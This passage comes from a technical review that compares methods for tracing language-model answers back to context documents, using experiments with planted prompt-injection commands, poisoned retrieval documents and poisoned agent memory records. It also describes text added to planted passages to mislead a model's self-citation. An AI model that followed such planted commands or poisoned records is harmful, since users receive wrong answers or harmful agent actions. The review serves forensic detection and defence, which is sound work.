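where $\alpha(B)$ does not grow with the number of documents. With $B=4$, for example, the limit is $\alpha(4)/16$ for the second order and $\alpha(4)/64$ for the third. Each limit applies to all documents together, so only a few of them can have strong interactions, however long the context is.

Under this condition, the algorithm estimates all leave-one-out values with an error of order $\varepsilon$, with constant probability, in

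$$O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

evaluations. This number does not depend on $n$. Sketching $\varphi$ itself instead of its gradient would take roughly $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations.

Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor, unless $n$ is so small that evaluating every document takes fewer calls. Their proof uses functions of the form $w^\top Aw$, where $A$ is a random matrix. Finding the leave-one-out values for these functions means finding the diagonal of $A$, and each evaluation gives at most two products of $A$ with a vector. If the algorithm has too few products, many diagonal entries are still partly random, so at least one of its estimates is likely to be far off. The bound doesn't rule out faster methods that examine the model's computations in other ways.

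The number of evaluations doesn't depend on $n$, but it can be large. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing an error of at most $\alpha(4)/16$ with 95 percent probability takes about 14,800 evaluations. For 200 documents, the algorithm would therefore evaluate each document directly. The guarantee would save evaluations if each of the 26,000 tokens in those documents were a separate unit. The constants probably overestimate the number needed, but no experiment has yet shown how many evaluations a long context needs.

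### What the first test of sketching shows

Each evaluation also takes longer than a plain call because it computes a gradient and its higher derivatives. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' timings, a backward pass takes roughly four times as long as a forward pass, so even an ordinary gradient, which needs both, takes about as long as five plain calls.

The algorithm also masks documents instead of deleting their text. It multiplies the attention that a document's tokens receive by $1-w_i$, then rescales the weights in each head so they add up to 1. At $w_i=1$, this is equivalent to deleting the document while leaving all other tokens at their original positions. Ordinary deletion shifts the later text to earlier positions, so masking and deletion can give different scores.

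Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B with 12 short news items. The question was what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated, and only the seventh item contained the answer, blue. They evaluated this item exactly, because it had the largest gradient, and kept it in the context while sketching the other 11. The higher-order terms then shrank over the four orders they measured, which is consistent with stability.

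Setting the decisive item aside makes the condition much easier to meet. In the example where the log-odds fall from 6 to −6, the Taylor series converges only up to $w_i\approx0.56$, so adding terms would never give the effect of removing the document completely. Choosing the item by its gradient is risky because a document that determines the answer can have a tiny gradient.

With eight random directions per trial, the estimates varied less than those from sketching $\varphi$ itself. But eight gradients alone take about as much compute as 40 plain calls, while exact leave-one-out needs 12. Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that direct evaluation may be faster at this size. The 11 sketched items were all irrelevant to the question, so the test did not require sketching to find a true source.

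## Which methods find planted documents best for their cost?

Planted documents let researchers check whether a method finds true sources, which the sketching test couldn't show. If the model would not have given the wrong answer without the planted documents, they must have caused it, so a method's results can be checked against their known positions. Wang and colleagues compared TracLLM with six other methods this way.

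### How the comparison works

Three of the six datasets, MuSiQue, NarrativeQA and QMSum, contain long documents, and the tests use 100 from each. GPT-3.5 generated a wrong answer to each question. At five random places in each document, the researchers inserted a command to give this answer. They then cut the document into 100-word passages.

The other three datasets imitate a search system. NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO (another set of search questions) come with databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. For each question, the researchers added five false documents to the database, any one of which is usually enough to produce the wrong answer. The system then retrieved 50 texts.

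Llama-3.1-8B generated the answers, and every method reported five texts. To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues let Shapley sampling and ContextCite run for about as long as TracLLM. In that time, Shapley sampling could use five random orders on the long documents and ten on the retrieved texts, and ContextCite could use 500 random removals. On the retrieved texts, precision and recall are equal because five texts are planted and each method reports five.

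| Method | MuSiQue: precision | Recall | Seconds | NQ: precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| Single-document score | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| Asking the model | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
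| Gradients | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.11 | 2 |

On MuSiQue, single-document scoring is as accurate as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. On the other datasets, it is at most three percentage points behind. Wang and colleagues found much the same with three other models. TracLLM and single-document scoring had a precision of 0.94 and 0.93 with Qwen-2-7B, 0.93 and 0.89 with GLM-4-9B, and 0.88 and 0.89 with Gemma-3-1B. (AttnTrace, which reads attention weights, did slightly better than both with Llama-3.1-8B and took 22 seconds.)

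### Why scoring one passage at a time does so well

Single-document scoring succeeds and leave-one-out fails because each of the five copies is enough to produce the wrong answer on its own. All five copies are missing in only about 16 of ContextCite's 500 removals (one in 32), which may be why it falls behind TracLLM.

With fewer copies, TracLLM has an advantage. The table shows recall averaged over three datasets for each kind of planted text:

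| Number planted | Commands: single-document | TracLLM | False documents: single-document | TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With one command per context, single-document scoring had a precision of 0.20 and TracLLM 0.24, or 1.0 and 1.2 planted passages found per context. This gap is odd, since the one command should be enough to produce the answer alone. It may arise because passage boundaries cut some commands in two. Neither half may then be enough to produce the answer, but TracLLM can still detect both halves with its other two scores.

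False documents stay whole, so boundaries can't explain the gap for them. Wang and colleagues suspect that TracLLM does better because it also measures each text's effect in combination with other texts.

Single-document scoring misses most planted texts when two texts work only together. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, one text in each pair contained the wrong answer and the other directed the model to use it. TracLLM's recall was 0.95 for pairs that worked as a command and 0.91 for pairs that relied on false information, compared with 0.14 and 0.36 for single-document scoring.

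This test didn't include leave-one-out, which should do well on such pairs because the answer is lost if either text is removed. Combining it with single-document scoring should handle both the five copies and the pairs. Running both methods would take about 196 seconds on MuSiQue with Llama-3.1-8B, half as long as TracLLM, and about 34 seconds on NQ, a quarter as long. TracLLM has an advantage when a context contains two pairs that are each enough to produce the answer, because the other two methods would miss every source, but the test had only one pair per context.

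### Shapley values with enough random orders

The first table makes Shapley sampling look much less accurate than TracLLM, but this is because five random orders are too few. With 20 orders, it caught up:

| Dataset | Shapley sampling: precision | Seconds | TracLLM: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.95 | 1,876 | 0.94 | 404 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.93 | 4,280 | 0.96 | 645 |
| QMSum | 0.98 | 1,703 | 0.98 | 359 |
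| NQ | 0.89 | 304 | 0.89 | 144 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 | 282 | 0.80 | 135 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.76 | 206 | 0.78 | 96 |

Shapley sampling therefore needs about two to seven times as long to reach the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues also compared the methods under different time limits, using ten MuSiQue contexts cut to 10,000 words. TracLLM was more accurate than both Shapley sampling and ContextCite when time was short. With more time, Shapley sampling caught up but ContextCite did not. Ten contexts is a small sample, but the result agrees with the larger test.

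### Asking the model for its sources

Self-citation uses the fewest model calls of the methods compared. In a single call, the model receives the numbered passages, the question and the answer, and lists the five passages that contributed most. Llama-3.1-8B found 74 percent of the false documents on NQ this way, but only 17 percent of the planted passages on MuSiQue.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o as the citing model. They then added text to the planted passages to mislead it about what to cite. The table shows recall:

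| Dataset | GPT-4o's citations | With misleading text | TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| QMSum | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| NQ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| HotpotQA | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.79 |

Without the misleading text, GPT-4o's self-citation did about as well as TracLLM at finding false documents, and better on HotpotQA. Adding the text reduced its recall by a third to a half. Self-citation may be good enough when nobody has tampered with the documents, but an investigator shouldn't rely on it after an attack.

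The table has only one set of TracLLM results, almost identical to those from the main test, so TracLLM probably wasn't tested with the misleading text. That text should affect TracLLM less, because TracLLM doesn't prompt the model for citations. But the text still changes the model's input, and a direct test would have shown how much this affects TracLLM.

### Weaknesses of the answer key

Recall on the long documents depends partly on where the passage boundaries fall. On MuSiQue, TracLLM's precision of 0.94 means that 4.7 of its five reported passages were planted. If these were 77 percent of all planted passages, each context had about 6.1. A command of about 20 words would explain this number, because it would cross a passage boundary about a fifth of the time. A method that reports five passages can therefore find at most 82 percent of the planted ones. The same limit is about 88 percent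 on NarrativeQA and 79 percent on QMSum. TracLLM was close to the limit on all three, so its lower recall on QMSum than on NarrativeQA doesn't mean that it did worse there. Precision is the better measure when there are more planted passages than a method can report.

Setting $K=5$ also helps every method, because it equals the number of planted texts. The test doesn't require a method to choose how many documents to return or to detect when no document caused the answer. An investigator doesn't know the number of sources and may be looking at an answer that came from the model's own knowledge. The comparison is still fair, since all the methods get the same help, but the precision figures are higher than an investigator should expect.

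A more serious problem is that a method can find many planted texts without identifying what caused the answer. Each command contains the wrong answer word for word. Because that answer is made up, few other passages will contain it, so an ordinary text search would probably find most of the uncut commands without any model calls. Wang and colleagues tested a similar method, which ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the answer's. On MuSiQue, its precision was 0.72 and its recall was 0.61, both within a percentage point of ContextCite's results with 500 calls.

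In another test, with ten wrong answers that differed from the correct one by a single word, TracLLM had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.69. Such a small change makes the true and false answers harder to tell apart by meaning, but a text search would still find the altered word. The pairs are a better test, because only one of the two texts contains the wrong answer.

Planted errors can leave traces in other datasets too. *BLADE* (2026) examines a dataset of failures in multi-agent systems, where the task is to find the step that caused the failure. One part of the dataset includes a log of the coordinating agent's instructions. In 636 of 811 runs, the planted step was the only one that didn't match the log. A method could find that step by comparing the steps with the log, so *BLADE* removes the log fields before testing any method.

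Wang and colleagues also ran two tests without malicious texts. In the first, they planted harmless statements of opinion, such as someone's favourite season, and asked about them. In one version the same statement appeared three times, and in the other the answer combined three different statements. TracLLM found 96 percent of the planted passages in both versions. In the second test, they planted nothing and used TracLLM to pick one text for each answer on NQ. GPT-4o-mini judged that 77 percent of these texts supported the answer, but this doesn't show that they caused it.

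### Seconds and calls

Wang and colleagues report cost in seconds on a server with four A100 graphics processors. The number of calls and the amount of text follow approximately from the steps of each method. The table assumes 112 passages, the average for MuSiQue:

| Method | Calls | Passages processed | Measured seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-document score | 112 | 112 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 112 | 12,400 | 192 |
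| ContextCite | 500 | 28,000 | 411 |
| TracLLM | about 1,000 | about 27,000 | 404 |
| Shapley sampling, 5 orders | 560 | 31,600 | 456 |
| Shapley sampling, 20 orders | 2,240 | 127,000 | 1,876 |

All methods except single-document scoring took about 15 milliseconds per passage. Running time is therefore a good measure of how much text the model processed, but not of how many calls a method made. For example, TracLLM takes about twice as long as leave-one-out but makes about nine times as many calls. The constant rate also suggests that leave-one-out did not reuse stored keys and values.

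Some comparisons, such as the one in *SkillShapley* (2026), instead give each method the same number of evaluations. *SkillShapley* estimates how much each step in an agent's written instructions contributes to the agent's success. Fixing the number of evaluations makes sense here because each one requires running the agent on test tasks.

### Removing the texts that TracLLM found

In their removal tests, Wang and colleagues planted three texts per question and deleted the five texts that TracLLM reported. The table shows how often the model gave the wrong answer:

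| Dataset | Nothing planted | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0% | 77% | 3% |
| NarrativeQA | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| QMSum | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| NQ | 5% | 50% | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 17% | 68% | 19% |
| MS-MARCO | 9% | 39% | 16% |

On five of the six datasets, the rate fell to within three percentage points of its level with nothing planted. On MS-MARCO it stayed seven points above that level, so TracLLM missed some texts that still affected the answer.

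This is good evidence that the reports contained true sources, and it doesn't depend on passage boundaries. But the test is lenient. Each report had room for two more texts than were planted, and removing a harmless passage along with the commands doesn't count against the method. Wang and colleagues don't give these figures for single-document scoring, which might have done equally well.

### Agent memory

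Some language model agents store records of past tasks and retrieve them later. An attacker can plant a record that makes the agent take a harmful action. Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on a healthcare agent that had 50 stored records in its context, three of them planted. Across five versions of the attack, TracLLM found 98 to 100 percent of the planted records. Removing the five records TracLLM reported cut the attack's success rate from 74–93 percent to at most 7 percent.

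*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a different method on agents whose memory contained 15 to 20 percent planted records. The method scores each retrieved record by removing it and running the agent again, which amounts to leave-one-out. It combines this score with a second one that measures how much the record contradicts similar records. On questions, deleting the most suspicious records cut the attack's success rate from 70 to 0 percent with GPT-4o and from 70 to 10 percent with DeepSeek. Deleting the same number of records at random left the rate at 74 percent with GPT-4o and 70 percent with DeepSeek.

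The random deletions are a control that TracLLM's removal test lacks, and they show that the choice of records mattered. But the success rate doesn't measure how many harmless records the method deleted, and the second score may account for part of the result. Tan and colleagues note that removing records one at a time may work less well when several act together. Leave-one-out has the same weakness with five copies.

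An answer key is harder to maintain when the agent writes to its own memory. An agent that retrieves a planted entry and acts on it may store what it did as a new entry. If the answer key lists only the original entries, a method that correctly finds the new one gets a lower precision score. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tracks planted content over several sessions and distinguishes the original entries from later ones that the content has spread to.

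An alternative to planting documents is to label what caused each action. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for more than 1,300 records of agents at work. A language model assigns the labels and human reviewers check them. The labels cover harmful actions, refusals to do something unsafe, and actions that served the user's task. But each record gets only one primary cause, so the labels can't show when either of two documents would have been enough to cause the action. Labelling also relies on judgement about the cause, whereas planting lets the experimenter control it.

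### Independent tests and newer models

Wang and colleagues, who developed TracLLM, also chose the attacks, the number of copies and the settings of the other methods. Their results could still be right, and they gave ContextCite far more calls than its default. But ContextCite also did best in its own developers' tests and worse in tests by CAMAB's developers, so independent replications would be valuable.

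No other group seems to have repeated the full comparison. In *AttnTrace*, Wang and colleagues report nearly the same figures for the older methods, down to the tenth of a second, which suggests they reused the earlier results. Trinh and colleagues ran TracLLM, ContextCite and AttriBoT independently, but they were testing how the methods handle facts the model already knows.

Two other papers use planted texts to test their own methods. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces answers to individual characters in retrieved texts and covers five attacks on NQ and MS-MARCO. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports that its method detects planted texts better and in less time than RAGForensics, which asks a language model to identify them. Neither result shows how TracLLM compares with single-document scoring.

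Most of the models in these tests are also old. TracLLM's main results come from Llama-3.1-8B, and even *MemAudit*, from 2026, uses GPT-4o. The newest model Wang and colleagues studied is GPT-5, from 2025, whose answers they traced with AttnTrace. Planted commands still made GPT-5 give the wrong answer in 60 percent of the MuSiQue contexts. There are no comparable results for models released in 2026. If those models ignore planted commands more often, tests with false documents and with texts that work only together will be more relevant, and single-document scoring did worse than TracLLM on both.

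## Does the score being searched measure real influence?

In the tests with planted documents, the model rarely gave the wrong answers without those documents, so nearly all support for these answers had to come from the context. But ordinary answers may draw on what the model learned in training or on text it has just written, and altering the context can change an answer by accident. In these cases, even a search that makes no grouping errors returns the wrong documents, because the value function it searches doesn't accurately measure their influence.

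### When the model already knows the answer

Trinh and colleagues tested how a passage's score changes once the model has learned the same material. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning (further training) on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six relevant passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning. When the models answered without any context, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2 to 76.6 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8 to 96.8 percent for Qwen3-8B.

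On these two models and Qwen3-32B, they ran ContextCite, AttriBoT, a version of TracLLM without the Shapley search, and TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context. They first measured how well each method's $k$ highest-ranked passages explain the accuracy of the original model. Let $a$ be the accuracy with the full context, with no context, with only the top passages, or with the rest:

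$$\text{utility}=\frac{a_{\text{top}}-a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{full}}-a_{\text{none}}},\qquad \text{removal impact}=\frac{a_{\text{full}}-a_{\text{rest}}}{a_{\text{full}}-a_{\text{none}}}.$$

The quality score is the geometric mean of the two. They then compared each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning, using a measure of agreement that gives most weight to the top places and is 1 for identical rankings. The table shows quality for $k=3$, followed by agreement:

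| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.56 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.39 | 0.38 / 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.13 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.43 / 0.36 | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.53 / 0.36 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.66 / 0.37 |

TracLLM had the highest quality in seven of the nine combinations of model and $k$. With Qwen3-32B, its top three passages alone restored the whole gain from the context, but removing them eliminated only 44 percent of that gain, so the other three passages could supply much of the same information.

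Small differences in quality mean little for Llama. Removing TracLLM's top passage eliminated 75 percent of the gain from the context, while removing its top two eliminated only 38 percent. For three of the four methods, every utility and removal impact is a multiple of one eighth after rounding, which suggests that this gain was small or that the accuracies were heavily rounded.

Two random rankings of six passages would have an average agreement of about 0.33. For AttriBoT and TracLLM on the two smaller models, fine-tuning therefore left almost nothing of the original ranking. This is probably because removing any one passage has little effect once the model can answer without the passages, so small accidental differences decide the order. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, but its rankings were not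 much more stable.

A lower score can be correct by the causal standard, although Trinh and colleagues call the scores unfaithful. The model's prior knowledge acts like a second copy of the passage that removal tests cannot delete. Even the Shapley value, which divides credit between copies in the context, cannot correct for this knowledge, because the model has the same weights in every context the value averages over.

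The study also tested whether the scores could identify which passages came from the fine-tuning texts. The best method was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and changing the cutoff didn't help. But the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without context and the original model could not. The fine-tuned model may not need any of the passages to answer these questions, so removing passages may have little effect. The labels also record which passages came from the fine-tuning texts, and these may not be the passages the model used for its answer.

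Fine-tuning is an imperfect substitute for learning during the original training, and it can change a model in other ways. A control model fine-tuned on unrelated texts would have shown how much of the change in rankings came from the new information. The results do show that a passage can score low either because it is irrelevant or because the model has already learned the information in it.

### Scoring the answer with no documents

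To help tell these cases apart, the investigator can use one short call to score the original answer with an empty context, which gives $v(\varnothing)$. Suppose the answer about pandas has a probability of 0.97 with the full context and 0.95 with no documents. Together, the documents raised the probability by only 0.02, and in most cases none of them is an important source.

However, a small difference can hide two large effects that cancel. Suppose a model gives the correct release date with probability 0.9 when it has no documents. A page with a false date lowers this to 0.1, and adding a page with the correct date brings it back to 0.9. The no-context check shows no difference, but removing the correct page would lower the probability by 0.8. The correct page's Shapley value is 0.4, and the false page's is −0.4.

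The check shows that the model could have answered without the documents, but it may still have used them. For example, it may have taken the version number from the pandas passage even though it could have recalled it. Editing the passage to name a different version could test this. If the answer changes to match, the model is using the passage, even though deleting it makes no difference. But the edited passage creates a new context, and the model may treat a claim that contradicts what it learned in training differently from one that agrees with it.

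If an answer has a low probability without the documents, that doesn't prove the model lacked the knowledge, either. An answer that begins "According to the article" is unlikely when there is no article, whatever the model knows. A passage can also help the model recall a fact that the passage doesn't contain, for example by naming a person the question only describes.

The same call provides the baseline missing from the single-document score. Subtracting $v(\varnothing)$ brings the scores of irrelevant passages down to about 0, even when the model often guesses the answer. Trinh and colleagues use this correction with log-probabilities in their version of TracLLM.

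### Tracing influence through generated text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that takes a birth year from a document and writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the first sentence stays fixed while ContextCite scores the second, removing the document may have no effect on the age.

Scoring both sentences together would find the document, but in a long answer it would also credit documents that affected only sentences irrelevant to the conclusion. CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, instead follows the influence from sentence to sentence:

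1. For each generated sentence, score the influence of every prompt sentence and every earlier generated sentence, using any attribution method.
2. Replace negative scores with 0, and divide the rest by their sum so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply the scores along each path from a prompt sentence to the conclusion, and add up the paths.

Suppose the sentence about the birth year gets 0.9 of its influence from a biography and 0.1 from a page with today's date. The sentence about the age gets 0.7 from the sentence before it, 0.05 directly from the biography and 0.25 from the page with the date. Direct influence alone would rank the page with the date first. Adding the path through the earlier sentence gives the biography

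$$0.05+0.7\times0.9=0.68,$$

and the page with the date 0.32. If $A$ is the matrix of direct influences, the sum over all paths is

$$A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

The sum is finite because influence only runs forward in the text.

With leave-one-out, this takes few additional calls. A single call with one document removed shows that document's effect on every generated sentence, so a 20-sentence answer from 200 documents takes about 220 calls instead of 200.

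CAGE's developers tested it with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One dataset consisted of arithmetic problems with added distractor sentences. The developers counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the influence was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With leave-one-out on Llama 3 8B, CAGE raised average coverage from 26 to 44 percent. It improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method, by 40 percent on average.

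They also removed the highest-ranked prompt sentences one by one and measured how fast the probability of the output fell. CAGE did better than direct influence in all 120 comparisons, by 11 to 16 percent on average depending on the dataset and models. This is consistent evidence that the paths matter, but the prompts were far shorter than 200 passages, and the distractors, which read "Unrelated sentence.", were easy to recognize.

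Dividing by the sum can make documents look influential even when the model can answer without them. If removing one document lowers the log-probability by 0.02, removing another lowers it by 0.01 and nothing else has any effect, CAGE gives them shares of 2/3 and 1/3. The shares always add up to 1, even if the documents barely mattered, so an investigator also needs the original scores or the no-context check. Replacing negative scores with 0 also hides documents that made the answer less likely. In an ablation on 100 inputs, leaving out both steps made the results worse, but they were still better than those from direct influence alone.

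*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) also removes both prompt sentences and generated ones. Its method, AttriCoT, fits a linear formula to the resulting log-probabilities for each later sentence. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, it improved on an earlier sentence-masking method by up to 15 to 30 percent, depending on the model, as measured by removal curves. Like CAGE, AttriCoT keeps the wording of the remaining text fixed. Removing a document and letting the model write its reasoning again captures lines of reasoning absent from the original text, but Wei and colleagues point out that this takes much more computation.

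The same problem arises across several turns of a conversation, where a method may find the assistant's earlier summary and miss the document it was based on (*Tokengeist*, 2026). *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also adds up direct and indirect paths, in models that reason about images.

An investigator could use the labels in *CiteEval* (2025) to decide which sentences to trace this way. The labels distinguish sentences that retrieved text supports, sentences that follow only from earlier parts of the answer, and sentences that rest on the model's own knowledge. But these labels come from reading the text, so they can't establish what caused the model to write a sentence.

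### Side effects of removal

Removing a document can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. If the question is whether John visits San Francisco, removing that sentence creates evidence that wasn't in the original context. Removal also shortens the context and moves later text to earlier positions, and either change can affect the answer's probability.

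Two alternatives keep the remaining tokens in their original positions. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in model reasoning, replaces each removed word with as many placeholder tokens as the word had. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text in place but prevents the model from attending to the tokens that would otherwise be removed.

| | Deletion | Placeholders of equal length | Attention masking |
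|---|---|---|---|
| Later text keeps its position | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the model reads in the gap | Nothing | Filler | Nothing |
| Shorter calls | Yes | No | Only if the model skips masked tokens |
| Access needed | Input text | Input text | The model's computations |

None of the three methods repairs the reference to Charlie. Placeholders also make inclusion tests require much more computation. Scoring each of 200 passages alone means processing 200 passages in total with deletion, but the equivalent of 40,000 if placeholders fill the rest of the context. Someone who runs the model can avoid this by deleting the tokens and giving the remaining ones their original position numbers. This is equivalent to masking in every layer, though the model's training may have included few such large gaps in position numbers.

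Filler also introduces bias. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out a quarter of an image left one standard image classifier's predictions largely unrelated to the image. Another type of model, which can drop parts of an image entirely, avoided this bias. A context in which 100 of 200 documents are placeholders may be just as unfamiliar to a language model.

The CAGE experiments replaced removed sentences with tokens that normally mark the end of a text, both when computing leave-one-out scores and when testing them. If these tokens disturb the model, the test won't reveal it.

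*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* averages over every token that could stand in a given position, weighting each by its probability, so it doesn't need to choose a filler. This suits single tokens, but a passage of 130 tokens has far too many possible replacements to average over.

*Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) directly compared deletion and masking in a model that judges sentiment in recorded speech. In 728 comparisons, the effects of deleting and masking the most influential word agreed moderately for the intensity of the sentiment, but only weakly for the probability of its class. The masking came after a language model had processed the whole sentence, so the other words' representations could still carry information about the masked word. Liaw and colleagues prevent this by masking in every layer. There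 seems to be no comparable measurement for a generative model with a long context, so it is unknown how much the choice between deletion and masking matters for 200 retrieved passages.

An investigator can at least estimate the size of the side effects. In leave-one-out on 200 documents, most documents are irrelevant, so the spread of their scores shows how much the answer's probability changes when an arbitrary passage is removed. For a group search, removing a few random groups of the same size gives a similar baseline, and a source should score clearly above the baseline.

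### Comparing texts when probabilities are unavailable

With black-box access, comparing answers by the words they share can be badly misleading. Suppose the original answer is "The second season of Andor premieres on April 22, 2025." If the new answer only changes "April" to "June", nine of its ten words match. If it is "It comes out on 22 April 2025", only four of seven match, even though the date is correct. For short factual answers, extracting the key fact (here, the date) and comparing only that is safer.

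If the model samples its output, the investigator can estimate an answer rate, the share of outputs that give the original answer. Unlike the probability of one fixed text, this rate also counts outputs that word the answer differently, but each output shows only whether the model gave that answer.

Suppose a model is known to give the original answer 90 percent of the time with the full context, and removing one document would lower that rate to 60 percent. A different answer on a single call without the document is weak evidence that the document matters, because it would occur 10 percent of the time even if the document were irrelevant. With 20 independent calls, an investigator can treat the document as irrelevant if the original answer appears at least 16 times. This rule is wrong about 4 percent of the time when the document is irrelevant and about 5 percent of the time when removing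 it lowers the rate to 60 percent. If the full-context rate is also unknown, reaching similar error rates takes about 40 calls on each context.

Testing many documents requires stricter rules. With 20 calls for each of 200 documents, the investigator generates 4,000 answers and still wrongly flags about eight of the 195 irrelevant documents. Making 40 calls per document and flagging those with at least 11 different answers reduces this to about 0.3 and misses about 4 percent of sources with a rate of 0.6, but it takes 8,000 answers. Making 20 calls for every document, then testing only the flagged ones again with 40 new calls each, takes about 4,500 answers in total but misses about 8 percent of such sources.

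A sequential test saves more calls by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Each matching answer adds $\ln(0.9/0.6)=0.41$ to a running total, and each different answer subtracts $\ln(0.4/0.1)=1.39$. The investigator stops when the total reaches 2.94 in either direction, which keeps both error rates at about 5 percent. Eight matching answers in a row are enough to stop, and so are three in a row that don't match. An irrelevant document takes roughly 12 calls on average instead of 20.

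Shapley estimates already average over many calls. If adding a document raises the answer rate from 0.6 to 0.9 in every random order, the average over 20 orders has a standard error of about 0.13, so the effect of 0.3 is usually detectable. But TracLLM averages only the four largest of 20 effects, which works badly when each result is a sampled yes or no. If the answer rate is 0.6 with or without an irrelevant group, adding the group appears to produce the answer in 24 percent of orders by chance. About three quarters of the time, this happens in at least four of the 20 orders, and the group gets the maximum score of 1.
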